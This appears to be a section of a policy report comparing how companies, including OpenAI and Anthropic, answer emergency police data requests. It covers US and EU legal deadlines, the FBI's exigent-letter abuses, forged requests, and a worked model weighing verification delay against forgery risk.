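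Keeping one desk staffed around the clock costs a lot for very little work if a company has few emergencies. Airbnb received 29 emergency requests from the EU in 2024, which would be about seven a year for each person on the rota. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, received none from any country in the second half of 2025. Companies like these are more likely to have someone on call, and the turnaround time then includes waking that person up and getting them logged in. Companies with steady work can keep people at their desks, and Microsoft says it has a team that works around the clock.

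### Outsourced request portals

In the SIRIUS survey, 61% of officers preferred to send requests through an online portal, 21% by email and 15% through a single point of contact. Large companies often build their own portal, while others pay an outside firm to run one.

One such firm is Kodex, whose guide *Law enforcement data request management* also advertises its product. The guide describes a network in which 15,000 government agencies and 150,000 investigators submit requests. Kodex verifies each investigator once, and every company on the network can then rely on that check and see whether a new request fits the investigator's earlier behavior. A single company receives too few requests from most officers to notice an unusual one on its own.

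Kodex also puts requests into one queue, labels them with the type of legal process and the deadline, and sends the data back over an encrypted channel. It says that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, cut the time its team spent verifying requesters by 99.9%, but the guide gives no starting point. If checking an officer used to take an hour, it would now take under four seconds, which would mean that Coinbase's staff barely check identity and trust Kodex to have done it. The figure is a vendor's claim about its own product and covers only verification.

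Kodex also says that at most companies, answering police requests is only part of someone's job. A portal can check identities in advance and make incomplete requests less common. But section 2702 leaves the provider to judge whether a danger is real, so a request that arrives at three in the morning waits until someone at the company reads it.

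## Deadlines written into law

European law now limits how long companies can take to act on emergency requests. Since 18 August 2026, authorities in one EU country have been able to order a provider in another to hand over data within eight hours if someone's life is in danger. Since June 2022, they have been able to order a website to take down terrorist content within one hour. Companies' own figures describe what they usually manage, whereas these deadlines reflect what a legislature thinks every provider can be made to meet, including small and unwilling ones.

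### Production orders under the e-Evidence Regulation

The eight-hour rule comes from Regulation (EU) 2023/1543, usually called the e-Evidence Regulation, which applies in every member state except Denmark. Previously, police who wanted to compel a provider in another country generally had to go through that country's authorities. Now a judge or prosecutor can send a European Production Order straight to the provider. According to the text published by Lexaris, an online collection of legislation, the rules cover phone, email and messaging services, domain registrars, and services for which storing users' data is "a defining component". They apply wherever the company keeps the data. A chatbot would probably be covered only if it fit the storage category, and its developer could argue that it does not.

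Each provider must name an addressee in the EU, either one of its own offices or, if it has none there, a legal representative. In principle, this solves the problem prosecutors and judges reported most often in Eurojust's survey, which was finding out how and where to send a request. If the addressee misses the deadline in an emergency, the authority may send the order to any other office or representative the provider has in the EU.

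Orders for more sensitive data need approval from a higher authority. A prosecutor can order a provider to hand over a subscriber's details or the IP address that identifies a user. Only a judge can approve an order for messages or most traffic data, such as a device's location, and the suspected offence must usually carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. In an emergency, police may order identifying data without prior approval if their national law allows this in domestic cases. They must then get approval within 48 hours, or withdraw the order and delete the data or restrict its use. Police still need a judge's approval before ordering messages in an emergency, and the time this takes does not count towards the eight hours.

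An ordinary order gives the provider ten days. If it concerns messages or traffic data, the issuing authority usually also has to notify the authorities in the provider's country. They can block the order if it breaches an immunity or press freedom, clearly violates a fundamental right, would lead to someone being tried twice for the same act, or concerns something that is not a crime in their country. The provider normally holds the data for up to ten days while they decide. In an emergency, it must deliver the data within eight hours without waiting for their decision, and they have 96 hours to object. If they object, the police must delete the data or restrict its use. Lawmakers shortened the wait largely by moving this review to after delivery.

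The provider has little say over an order, though it can report that one is incomplete, contains obvious errors, is impossible to carry out, or appears to breach an immunity or press freedom. The issuing authority must justify the emergency in the order, so the provider does not decide whether it is real, as an American company does under section 2702. If the provider asks for clarification, for example because a username is missing, the eight-hour deadline is suspended until the authority replies, which can take up to five days.

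Member states must be able to fine a provider up to 2% of its worldwide annual turnover. Under the preamble, they should be lenient with a very small company that misses an emergency deadline because it had no staff working at night, as long as it then sends the data without undue delay. Enforcement is too slow to help in an emergency, because if a provider ignores an order, the authority in its country has five working days just to decide whether to recognize the order.

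### What counts as an emergency in Europe

The EU defines an emergency as an "imminent threat to the life, physical integrity or safety of a person", while Section 2702 requires a "danger of death or serious physical injury". The EU definition is stricter about time, since the American exceptions no longer require an immediate danger. Police hunting a suspect hours after a fire, as in the Louisiana case, might not meet the EU definition. But it is broader about harm, because a threat to someone's safety need not involve serious injury.

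The EU definition also covers threats to critical infrastructure if disrupting it would put people in imminent danger, including through serious harm to basic supplies or to the core functions of the state. A cyberattack on a regional power grid would probably qualify. An American provider that received a request about the same attack would have to believe that the blackout could kill or seriously injure someone, which is easier to believe if a hospital loses power than if a tax office does.

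In another respect, the EU rules are narrower than Section 2702, because authorities can issue production orders only in criminal proceedings or to find a convicted person who has absconded. A European officer looking for a suicidal teenager will usually have no crime to investigate, and so still depends on the company's willingness to help.

### The first months of the new rules

Many governments were not ready when the rules took effect. A few weeks earlier, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy (2026), an American policy group, reported that fewer than a quarter of member states had passed the national legislation the system needs. On the day itself, *EU E-Evidence Regulation Now Fully in Force* (2026) counted twelve countries with legislation, six with drafts and nine with no visible progress.

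Companies were even further behind. The German government expected about 9,000 providers to register, but only 193, or about 2%, registered by the deadline. Germany can fine a company up to €500,000 or 2% of its turnover for failing to register. Some of the 9,000 may have registered in another country, and most of the largest American companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. In DCU's *The e-Evidence Package*, the consultant Maureen King cites estimates that Ireland will receive hundreds of thousands of orders a year for more than 600 providers. In August, Ireland could receive orders but not yet issue them.

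The computer system meant to carry the orders was also unfinished. In July the European Commission suggested using secure email, secure cloud services or the providers' own platforms instead, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. Until the system works everywhere, a provider may receive orders by several routes and have to check the sender differently on each.

Authorities have nevertheless started to use the new power. Morrison Foerster told clients in late September that the first orders had gone out. *e-Evidence Orders are coming, what can your organisation do to prepare?* (Morgan, Guard and Rexin) lists Germany, Finland, Italy, Slovakia and Sweden among the countries whose authorities can issue them. It adds that an order can go only to an addressee in a country that has passed its legislation, so some providers remain out of reach. In November, *A Prosecutor in Another Country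 Wants Your Data in 8 Hours* (Handsche, 2026) described the deadline to network operators as an on-call problem and warned that a company may have deleted the logs by the time an order comes.

None of these accounts includes how long a provider took to answer an emergency order, so there is no record yet of whether providers meet the eight-hour deadline. The Commission is to publish annual statistics that separate emergencies from other cases, which should provide that record.

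An American company that obeys a European order for messages may also break the Stored Communications Act. Under the Regulation, the provider can object on these grounds, and the issuing authority must then review its order. If the authority upholds the order, a court decides. The provider only has to preserve the data in the meantime. An order with an eight-hour deadline may therefore lead to a court case if it seeks messages held by an American company. Orders for names and IP addresses do not raise this problem.

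### Removing terrorist content within an hour

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* on terrorist content online is the closest legal comparison to a government order to restrict an AI model, because it requires companies to remove content. It covers services that store users' material and make it public, such as social networks and video sites, but not email or private messages. A host must remove the item, or block access to it throughout the EU, within one hour of receiving a removal order. Member states must be able to fine a host up to 4% of its global turnover if it systematically or persistently fails to do so.

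Several other rules make the one-hour deadline achievable. An order must contain the exact web address, the reasons, a time stamp and an electronic signature. Every host must publish a contact point for receiving orders, and the Commission keeps a public register of the authorities that can issue them, so the host can check the sender quickly. Except in an emergency, an authority must explain the procedure and deadlines to a host at least 12 hours before sending that host its first order. If the order is unclear or a technical fault prevents removal, the hour starts only once the authority or the host has fixed the problem.

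The authority in the host's home country reviews a removal order from abroad after the host has taken the content down. It has 72 hours to do so, and if it finds a serious breach, the host must restore the content immediately. The host therefore has to be able to reverse each removal.

The one-hour deadline applies to all hosts, including small companies with no one on duty at night. However, the preamble calls for contact points that are accessible at any time only at hosts "exposed to terrorist content". A national authority assigns that status by formal decision, for instance after a host receives two final removal orders within a year. According to the European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2024), no host had that status by the end of 2023. In a survey of 48 European hosts cited in the report, small companies often had no round-the-clock service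 and knew little about the rules.

The Commission knew of at least 349 removal orders by the end of 2023, and hosts complied on time with 97% of them. In the other ten cases, all involving one host, the content stayed up for more than an hour. Spain's first two orders, in April 2023, concerned a document on Telegram and a video on the Internet Archive. Both were removed within the hour, although neither host then had a legal representative in the EU. But 249 of the 349 orders came from Germany after the Hamas attack of October 2023, and most of those went to Telegram, so the 97% largely reflects how a few hosts responded to one police force over a few weeks.

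The Dutch record is better evidence because it covers a longer period and comes from an outside evaluation. WODC's *Evaluation of Implementation Act on the Regulation on Terrorist Content Online* (2026), commissioned under Dutch law, found that the national authority issued about 330 orders in 2024 and 2025. Hosts complied with almost all of them in time. The Dutch orders were about a fifth of the EU total, which implies roughly 1,650 orders across the EU.

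WODC found that the main delay comes before the authority issues a removal order. Its staff search for content by hand, several people assess it, and the authority asks the police whether removing it would disrupt an investigation. About three quarters of the flagged material never leads to an order, either because it isn't clearly terrorist content or because it disappears first. The one-hour limit covers none of this work. A government that wanted an AI model restricted would also have to assess the danger and consult other agencies before the company's deadline started to run.

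A company's contact form can leave out steps that the law requires of the government. Meta accepted removal orders through a web form, and the Spanish authorities complained that they could not use it to send the advance notice or to copy in the authority of Meta's home country.

Fast removals can also be mistaken. WODC found no sign that the Dutch authority was removing lawful material, but nobody had appealed an order, so no court had tested its judgments. FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, found that the way authorities and platforms moderate such content can disproportionately affect Muslims and Arabic speakers.

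The comparison with AI has limits. A removal order identifies one item by its address, and hosts already have tools to hide it. An order to restrict a model might have to describe a dangerous capability instead of giving an address, and might interrupt work for many customers who have done nothing wrong.

### The Budapest Protocol and national laws

Outside the EU, the main attempt at common rules is the Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on cybercrime. It defines an emergency as a significant and imminent risk to a person's life or safety, and does not mention infrastructure. In an emergency, police can ask a round-the-clock contact point in another country to get data from a provider there, without a full treaty request. They can also make a full treaty request and ask for it to be handled urgently. Neither route has a deadline in hours.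 The Protocol opened for signature in 2022 and needs five ratifications to take effect. By the end of 2023, only Serbia and Japan had ratified it.

The Council of Europe's *Emergency requests for the immediate disclosure of data stored in another jurisdiction* (2016) includes governments' answers to a questionnaire, which show how much national laws differed while the Council was exploring rules for such requests. Austria replied that its providers could not disclose data to police in an emergency without prior authorization. Australia allowed phone companies to disclose customer records to prevent a "serious and imminent threat to the life or health of a person", which is broader than the American wording because it covers "health" but stricter because the threat must be "imminent". In Bulgaria a provider needed a court's authorization and then had 72 hours to disclose the data, unless the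 interior minister or the head of the security agency set a different deadline. Bulgarian law did not define an emergency, and in practice a request was urgent if the sender marked it so.

The Czech Republic described a power closer to a model restriction. Under its 2014 law on cybersecurity, a national agency could order measures against a cyberattack, including making an internet provider shut down its network "to the necessary extent". The answer includes no deadline or example of the power being used.

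### Binding deadlines and voluntary practice

| Rule | What the company must do | Deadline | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 2702 (US) | Nothing, but it may disclose data | None | None |
| e-Evidence Regulation, ordinary order | Hand over data | 10 days | 2% of worldwide turnover |
| e-Evidence Regulation, emergency order | Hand over data | 8 hours | 2% of worldwide turnover |
| Terrorist content regulation | Remove one item, or block it in the EU | 1 hour | 4% of worldwide turnover, for systematic or persistent failure |

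Snap and Meta report usual or average response times of 30 to 67 minutes for emergency requests. The eight-hour limit is seven to sixteen times as long, but it is a legal maximum. The rule is still unlikely to speed up companies that already answer within an hour. It could matter more for those that answer late, refuse or never reply. It cannot help when a company has no data to send.

Experience with the terrorist content rules suggests that a binding power can also make voluntary cooperation work better. Police often ask a host to remove content voluntarily before issuing an order. Europol's platform handled at least 14,615 such requests in the second half of 2023, compared with 349 orders in total since the rules began. The Commission reported that hosts had become more responsive to voluntary requests since the Regulation took effect. In Germany, removal orders fell from 482 in 2024 to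 245 in 2025, and Bundesnetzagentur's *Publication of Transparency Report 2025 on addressing terrorist content online* (2026) attributes this to hosts removing more content when the police first asked. The regulator did not have to start fine proceedings in any case. This evidence is only suggestive because the regulator doesn't publish the number of voluntary requests alongside the orders, and the amount of terrorist content may also have changed.

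The law could also slow responses. A company that used to accept an emergency form from a foreign officer could start to insist on a production order and treat eight hours as its target. Police would then spend time getting approval that they did not need before. It is too early to know whether this is happening.

Both EU regulations also required years of preparation before authorities could use them to act quickly. The EU published the terrorist content rules in May 2021, they began to apply in June 2022, and Spain sent its first order in April 2023. In January 2023 the Commission opened proceedings against 22 member states that had not properly named the responsible authorities. The Commission's report on the rules was due in June 2023 but came out eight months late, partly because governments and hosts sent their information late. Member states had three years to prepare for the e-Evidence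 Regulation, and more than half still missed the start date.

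## Delays, misuse and forged requests

A legal deadline does not help police who have no order yet. On June 2, 2007, a kidnapper took 18-year-old Kelsey Smith from a department store parking lot in Overland Park, Kansas. Police asked her carrier, Verizon, where her phone was. According to *Protecting the Vulnerable* (Johnson, 2021), Verizon did not comply because police had no subpoena. They got one four days later, and Verizon then located the phone. Searchers found her body 45 minutes later, according to FreedomWorks' *The Kelsey Smith Act Needs a Better Balance Between Safety and Privacy*.

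The request failed at the point of decision because section 2702 allowed Verizon to disclose the location but did not require it to. Verizon's handling explains only part of the four-day delay, which also includes the time police took to get the subpoena.

A faster answer might not have saved Kelsey Smith. Police eventually found that her killer murdered her on the day he kidnapped her, according to *The Kelsey Smith Act Would Force Cell Providers to Turn Private User*, an article by the digital rights group EFF. They would have needed her phone's location within hours. But an answer that day would have spared her family most of a four-day search, and in another kidnapping it could have helped police find the victim alive.

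### The Kelsey Smith laws

Kansas responded in 2009 with a law requiring carriers to give police a phone's location in an emergency, and by 2018 EFF had counted similar laws in 21 states. Bills in Congress have been less successful. Representative Kevin Yoder of Kansas failed to pass versions in 2015 and 2016 and tried again in 2018. U.S. Congress' *Kelsey Smith Act* (2026), introduced on March 2, would amend section 2703 to require disclosure of location in emergencies, and the House sent it to its Judiciary Committee. Ford (2026) reported in *Kelsey Smith Act advances in Ohio legislature, targeting faster abduction response times* that a similar bill was advancing in Ohio in July.

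These laws take the decision away from the company. Under the 2018 federal bill, police could have demanded a phone's location if someone had used it to call 911 within the past 48 hours, or if they had reasonable suspicion that the person carrying it was in an emergency with a risk of death or serious physical harm.

A law requiring carriers to share phone locations with police in emergencies is aimed at the few cases in which a carrier says no. Verizon was allowed to share a location in 2007 and did not. The libertarian-leaning think tank R Street considered such a law redundant in *Should police know your cellphone location anytime they want?*, because carriers can already share locations in emergencies and often do, which is a fair description of ordinary practice.

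### Warrants in the ordinary queue

Verizon was also involved in a more recent case, in which the police had warrants and still waited. *Why Wasn't Kristil Krug's Murderer Caught?*, an article in the Denver magazine 5280, describes how a stalker posing as an old boyfriend began sending messages to Kristil Krug of Broomfield, Colorado, in October 2023. The messages soon included threats. By mid-November a detective had sent warrants to Verizon and TextNow for data on the stalker's phone numbers, and to Google for data on his email account, asking for the data within 14 days. The Google warrant contained a typo, and the corrected version didn't go through until December 6.

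On December 14 Krug's husband killed her. Police then told the companies the matter was urgent, and Verizon provided the data within seven minutes and Google responded within six. The data linked the stalker's messages to IP addresses at the husband's workplace, and a jury convicted him of murder in 2025. The replies to the original warrants reached investigators weeks after her death, and one took three months.

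Verizon took seven minutes, well under the 30 to 70 minutes that other companies' figures suggest for a simple emergency request, probably because the police had already identified the accounts and written the warrants. If Verizon could find and send the records that quickly, the warrant had spent nearly all of the earlier month in a queue.

Triage therefore failed, and the police share the responsibility. According to 5280, Colorado law already required companies to provide data immediately when police believed that someone's life or safety was at risk. The stalker had threatened to "get rid of" Krug's husband, and officers had gone to check on the couple, but investigators did not make an emergency request until after Krug was murdered. Verizon says it receives more than 325,000 law enforcement demands a year, including 75,000 emergency requests, so an ordinary warrant about a stalker is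 easy to miss among the roughly 250,000 others.

The warning signs were again serious but not clearly urgent before the shooting at Evergreen High School, also in Colorado. On September 10, 2025, a 16-year-old shot two students, who survived, and then killed himself. Two months earlier, the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, had reported one of his posts to the FBI. The FBI opened an assessment of an unknown user discussing a mass shooting but described the threats as "non-specific in nature", according to Wyoming Public Media (2025). A company would have struggled to treat such a post as an emergency.

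Investigators used warrants instead. State representative Tammy Story testified that it can take three warrants to identify the person behind a post, according to The Gazette's *Bill to accelerate police access to online data clears Colorado committee* (2026). In this case the process took 75 days, and the results reached the sheriff's office two days after the shooting. The 75-day figure may be slightly too high, because it would mean the process began at the end of June, and the FBI says it opened its assessment in July.

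Sheriff Reggie Marinelli said the warrant would have revealed the user's email and home address, and that police could have stopped him if they had received this information sooner, according to KUNC's *Social media companies would have to respond more quickly to warrants* (2026). Nobody can know whether police would have stopped him, because they would still have had to judge a 16-year-old's vague posts correctly, but they could not visit him without a name.

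Colorado at the time allowed social media companies up to 35 days to answer a state warrant, according to the Jefferson County Sheriff's Office's *House Judiciary Committee to Hear Bill Aimed at Speeding Law Enforcement Access* (2026). If investigators served three warrants one after another and each took 25 days to answer, the companies' responses would take 75 days in total without any company missing a deadline. At 72 hours each, they would take nine days.

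Since August 12, 2026, Colorado has required social media platforms to answer warrants within 72 hours and run a staffed hotline for police, as Colorado Politics (2026) reported. Story's own bill would go further, requiring an acknowledgment within eight hours and setting a 24-hour deadline in certain situations. A federal proposal would give companies 72 hours to answer FBI subpoenas and warrants about credible threats, and seven more days for very large files.

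New Jersey followed in November with a law modeled on Oregon's "Kristil's Law", which Krug's family had promoted. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *New NJ law sets deadlines for tech firms on domestic violence warrants* (2026), social media companies have 72 hours to answer warrants in domestic violence and stalking cases, and other communications providers have five business days. Police must label each warrant "Immediate Response Required" so that companies can recognize its urgency at triage, which they apparently could not do with the Broomfield warrants. Under the five-day rule, Verizon's answer would have been due about two weeks or more before Krug's death. Enforcement could be weak because, according to *5280*, courts rarely hold a company in contempt for missing a warrant's deadline.

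### The FBI's exigent letters

The requests in these cases were genuine but too slow. Between 2003 and 2006, by contrast, phone companies gave the FBI records almost at once for emergencies that often did not exist. The Justice Department's Inspector General, who investigates misconduct in the department and the FBI, described the practice to Congress in *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice* (Fine, 2010).

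After the attacks of September 11, 2001, a phone company placed a fraud analyst in the FBI's New York office to help trace the hijackers' calls. At first the analyst supplied records in response to grand jury subpoenas. Later the FBI sent letters that cited "exigent circumstances" and promised that subpoenas would follow. In 2003 the practice spread to the new Communications Analysis Unit at FBI headquarters, and employees of three phone companies moved into its offices, where they could search their employers' databases.

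From March 2003 to November 2006, an FBI unit issued at least 722 exigent letters requesting records for more than 2,000 phone numbers. Most stated that agents had already sent subpoena requests to prosecutors, which was usually untrue. Many did not involve an emergency. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the FBI's Use of Exigent Letters and Other Requests* (2010) found that only 77 of the letters, or 11%, specified a date range. As a result, the FBI often received records for much longer periods than it needed.

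FBI staff also asked for records on at least 3,500 numbers without a letter, by email, by phone, in person or on post-it notes. Company employees offered "sneak peeks" as well, telling agents what a search would find or letting them look at the screen. One senior counterterrorism official compared it to "having the ATM in your living room". Often nobody recorded these requests, so there are no turnaround times, but looking at an employee's screen takes seconds.

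The phone companies' employees knew exactly who was asking, so requester verification worked, but they no longer triaged requests or decided whether to disclose the records. The FBI regarded these employees as part of its "team", and they sometimes drafted the letters for agents to sign, which meant that the people who should have checked whether an emergency was real were writing the claim that it was. Agents did not explain why they needed the records, and no FBI lawyer or supervisor had to approve a letter, so each side could assume that the other had checked. Some FBI employees told the Inspector General that they thought somebody else had reviewed the letters, and others said that the companies accepted them.

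The Inspector General concluded that this closeness and poor supervision contributed to serious abuses. In three investigations of leaks to the press, the FBI sought reporters' phone records without the Attorney General's approval, and in two it received records or other calling information. It kept one set of records in a database for more than three years.

According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, John Pistole, then a senior FBI official, understood that agents could get urgent information right away and "follow up with paper". Agents often never did. In 2006, after the Inspector General began asking questions, the FBI issued 11 defective legal demands to cover records it already had, some of which it had obtained more than three years earlier.

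A standing channel needs the closeness that made these abuses easy, because people can verify requests quickly when they know each other. But the phone companies and the FBI had dropped simple safeguards. Requiring a written reason, a date range and review by a company employee would have stopped many of the 722 letters and delayed the genuine ones by minutes. After the Inspector General's first report in March 2007, the FBI stopped using the letters, trained its staff and moved the phone companies' employees out of its offices. It later deleted the records for nearly 20% of the phone numbers involved.

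### Forged requests

In mid-2021, Apple and Meta gave users' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses to hackers who had forged emergency requests, according to Claims Journal's *Apple and Meta Gave User Data to Hackers* (2022), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The hackers' campaign began as early as January 2021 and targeted many companies. Bloomberg Law's *Apple, Meta Gave Data to Hackers Who Forged Legal Requests* (2022) noted that Snap also received a forged request. Bloomberg relied on three unnamed people, but Discord publicly confirmed that it had fulfilled a forged request.

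The hackers apparently sent the requests through compromised police email systems. Discord's staff confirmed that the request they received came from a genuine police account and took that as proof that a real officer had sent it. Discord learned only later that a hacker controlled the account. Apple, Meta and Discord have not said how quickly they sent the data, and the public learned of the Apple and Meta cases about nine months afterwards.

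One of three people familiar with the inquiry said the hackers used the data for harassment campaigns, and all three thought its main use might be financial fraud. The staff who sent the data had good reason to hurry. Allison Nixon, a researcher at the security firm Unit 221B, said that each mistake involved "a person trying to do the right thing", and that teams like theirs had often saved lives because the law let them act fast.

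By 2024 criminals were selling access to stolen government email accounts. The FBI alert *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (November 2024) warned companies that compromised American and foreign accounts were probably behind a rise in forged requests. In one case it describes, PayPal refused a forged treaty request about child trafficking that included a case number and a legal code. The FBI told reviewers to think critically about any claim of urgency, because criminals use urgency to rush the review.

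Kodex runs a portal that handles police requests for other companies. In one year it processed 1,597 emergency requests, and 485 of them (about 30%) failed a second check, according to Krebs on Security (2024). Kodex also suspended nearly 4,000 users with police accounts. A failed check doesn't prove forgery, since a real officer might not answer a query, and Kodex's customers include cryptocurrency exchanges, which attract thieves. The 30% is therefore a poor estimate of the forgery rate at Meta or Verizon, but it suggests that forgery is not rare.

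Impostors can also register on a company's own portal. In September 2025 Google confirmed that somebody had created a fraudulent account in its portal for police requests. Google disabled the account and said nobody had used it to make a request or obtain data.

Forgers may want more than data. Matt Donahue, the former FBI agent who founded Kodex, told Krebs on Security that prospective customers were worried about fake police requests to freeze or seize money in an account. A company that freezes accounts or restricts AI models at an official's request has to verify the request as carefully as one that discloses data.

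### Checks and the time they add

Companies can check a request in several ways, each with different gaps. An analyst can compare the sender's address with a list of trusted email domains kept by SIRIUS, the Europol and Eurojust project. This exposes an invented police force or a lookalike address, but it could not have exposed the Discord forgery.

Calling back is a stronger check, and the FBI advises reviewers who doubt a request to contact both the sender and the authority named as its source. The reviewer has to find the phone number independently, for instance in the agency's public directory, because a forger can put any number on a form. Apple may also ask the officer's supervisor to confirm the request, which makes it harder for an officer to invent an emergency alone.

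A portal that registers officers in advance, such as the one Kodex runs, does most of the checking before an emergency. Kodex also scores requesters on their history, so an officer with years of valid requests gets through faster than a newcomer. An officer who first registers at 3 a.m. because a child is missing has to wait for the checks and has no history to speed up the request.

A second reviewer checks the reasons for a request as well as the requester's identity, and could have questioned an exigent letter from a genuine FBI agent. This extra review would require more staff. Meta may receive roughly 10.6 emergency requests an hour worldwide. If a second reviewer spent ten minutes on each, about 1.8 more analysts would be busy at any moment. Covering that around the clock would take seven or eight more people, before allowing for leave.

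Companies do not publish how long these checks take, so the times in the table are rough estimates for a well-staffed team.

| Check | Added time | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of trusted email domains | Seconds | Invented agencies, lookalike addresses | Hacked genuine accounts |
| Registered portal | Seconds for a known officer, hours or more for a new one | Strangers, unusual behavior | Stolen or falsely registered accounts |
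| Call to an independently found number | 5 to 15 minutes, or hours if nobody answers | Most uses of a hacked mailbox | Real officers who exaggerate |
| Second reviewer | 5 to 10 minutes | Weak reasons, hurried mistakes | Forgeries that convince both reviewers |

Some of this time costs the person in danger nothing, because a 15-minute call during a ten-minute extraction delays delivery by only five minutes.

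### Weighing delay against forgery

Whether a check is worth its delay depends on how common forgeries are, how many of them it catches, and how much harm each mistake does. A company should check every request if

p × c × F > (1 − p) × D

where p is the share of requests that are forged, c is the share of forgeries the check catches, F is the average harm from obeying a forgery, and D is the average harm from delaying a genuine request.

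The following numbers are assumptions chosen only to show the method. Out of 1,000 emergency requests, 20 are forged. Calling back to check a request takes 15 minutes and catches 80% of forgeries. On average, obeying 50 forged requests does as much harm as one death. A 15-minute delay causes only one death per 2,000 genuine requests, because in most emergencies the person is already safe or beyond help. Shorter delays do proportionally less harm.

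Calling back on all 1,000 requests would then prevent harm equal to 20 × 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.32 deaths, while the delays would cause 980 / 2,000 = 0.49 deaths. The company would do better to trust everybody, and better still to call back selectively. Suppose 900 requests come from familiar officers and include two forgeries, while the other 100 come from strangers and include 18.

| Policy | Harm prevented | Harm from delay | Net benefit |
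|---|---|---|---|
| No calls | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Call on every request, then extract the data | 0.32 | 0.49 | −0.17 |
| Call on every request during a ten-minute extraction | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Call only on the 100 unfamiliar requests | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

With these values, calling to check every request before extracting data becomes worthwhile once about 3% of requests are forged. This threshold depends on the assumptions, and falls to about 1.2% if obeying a forgery does an average harm of 0.05 instead of 0.02. For Kodex, the forged share would be 3% if only one in ten of the 485 failed requests was a forgery. The example leaves out genuine requests that a check wrongly rejects, and including them would make checking less worthwhile.

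These harms don't fall equally on companies and the people involved. Someone whose address reaches a stalker may never learn how it got out, while a family whose child died as police waited for an answer will usually know which company was slow. Krebs on Security describes the choice as either possibly having "blood on their hands" or leaking a customer's record to the wrong person. Neither choice carries much legal risk in the United States, so publicity probably affects a company's decision more than liability does.

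### Civil liberties and the police reply

Civil-liberties groups want carriers to keep the power to refuse emergency requests. EFF argues that carriers protect customers from false claims when they can assess an emergency themselves, and that the federal Kelsey Smith bill would remove this protection while giving people almost no legal recourse after a wrongful disclosure. It cites two examples from an ACLU lawyer. In one, police in Anderson, California, pressured a person seeking a restraining order into claiming to have been held captive for six hours, then sent the phone company a false emergency request. In the other, police in Rochester, New York, obtained a suspect's location to strengthen their case, although they already knew where the suspect was.

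EFF also objects to the 48-hour rule for 911 calls, because someone who called for help yesterday may be in no danger today. It fears that the rule would discourage people who already distrust the police from calling. The bill would not have required anyone to tell users that police had located them, whereas the reporters in the exigent letters case did eventually find out. The ACLU (2016) accepted in testimony to Congress that phone location can be a powerful tool for public safety, but wanted limits on when the government may get it.

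The police and victims' families reply that delay also harms people. Kelsey Smith's mother said a prompt answer would have ended the search much sooner, according to Fox News. Raj Mukherji, the former prosecutor who sponsored New Jersey's law, said a search warrant "isn't a polite suggestion". Marinelli told Colorado legislators that Story's bill would not expand the government's power or weaken privacy, since its purpose was to learn from past mistakes.

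The argument for deadlines is strongest for warrants, because a judge has already reviewed the request and a deadline only shortens the wait for the company's response. The Krug and Evergreen cases support such deadlines, but they don't support compulsory disclosure without a judge's review, which the Kelsey Smith bills would require. The 2007 case does support that requirement.

Two Colorado legislators, one of them a former judge, said that Story's warrant bill raised problems under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. Besides setting deadlines, the bill would require companies to report threats. One of the two legislators praised the 72-hour law as "carefully drafted" to avoid Fourth Amendment problems. Joel Benjamin, a software engineer, told the committee that companies would use AI to flag posts and send thousands of harmless ones to the police.

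Fast disclosure with strict review afterwards could partly satisfy both sides. The EU takes this approach with its 48-hour limit for approving emergency orders for identifying data. The FBI also promised paperwork afterwards, but nobody outside the unit tracked whether it arrived, and FBI lawyers who learned of the letters in 2004 did not stop them. The practice ended only after the Inspector General published his findings in March 2007, four years after the unit sent its first letter.

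## How AI companies exchange urgent information with police

AI developers have set up channels for police requests like those at social networks, but police rarely use them in emergencies. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, received 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of 2026. Snap received about 38 emergency requests a day from four countries in the second half of 2025. Most urgent messages between OpenAI and police are now law enforcement referrals, in which the company reports a user on its own initiative. In the best-documented case, OpenAI decided against referring a user who killed eight people about eight months later.

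### OpenAI's emergency clause

OpenAI (2026) requires governments to submit every request through a portal run by Kodex, under a policy that took effect on January 1, 2026. American police normally need a subpoena or court order to get account details and a warrant to get conversations. An Irish subsidiary handles users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and it requires Irish police to have an order authorized by a judge.

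Both the American and Irish companies may disclose data without legal process if they believe this is necessary to prevent an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury. The officer must describe the emergency, specify the records and the period they cover, and explain why there is no time to get legal process and how the data would help avert the emergency.

This is a stricter test than the one in section 2702. The detective in the Louisiana arson case, who asked hours after the fire was out where a suspect had been, would have struggled to explain to OpenAI how the records would prevent an injury.

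OpenAI's policy gives no response time. The company normally notifies users before it discloses their data, but it may hold back the notice in an emergency. A separate clause covers government requests to remove or restrict individual pieces of content. Each request must come in writing from an official email address, explain the legal basis and identify the content. OpenAI then considers its own usage rules, the legal basis and the effect on users' human rights. The clause has no emergency procedure and does not cover models.

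### How often police use the channel

From July to December 2025, OpenAI received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one, about a single account. Snap produced some data for about two thirds of American emergency requests. OpenAI disclosed data more often when police had legal process, doing so for 62 of 75 requests for content and 146 of 224 requests for other data. It did not explain why it disclosed nothing in response to the other nine emergency requests. Officers may have left out details that the policy requires, asked about people who had no account, or described situations that were not emergencies.

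OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests for January to June 2026, or one every six and a half days, compared with one every 18 days previously. Requests for non-content data grew about as fast, from 224 to 620, so emergency requests remained between 3% and 4% of the total.

OpenAI's 28 emergency requests in six months would take 14 hours if each took half an hour, so the company probably relies on people who are on call. With five people on the rota, each would handle about one emergency a month and get much less practice than an analyst at Meta.

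Anthropic uses the same threshold of death or serious physical injury. In the second half of 2025, the latest period in its fourth report, it received no emergency requests, so the report cannot show how quickly its staff would answer one. It received two requests for content, 20 for non-content data and seven to preserve data. It provided data for both content requests and seven of the non-content requests. Anthropic also asks agencies to approach its customers directly where possible, which makes sense when the customer is a business but not when the customer is a person who is in danger or dangerous.

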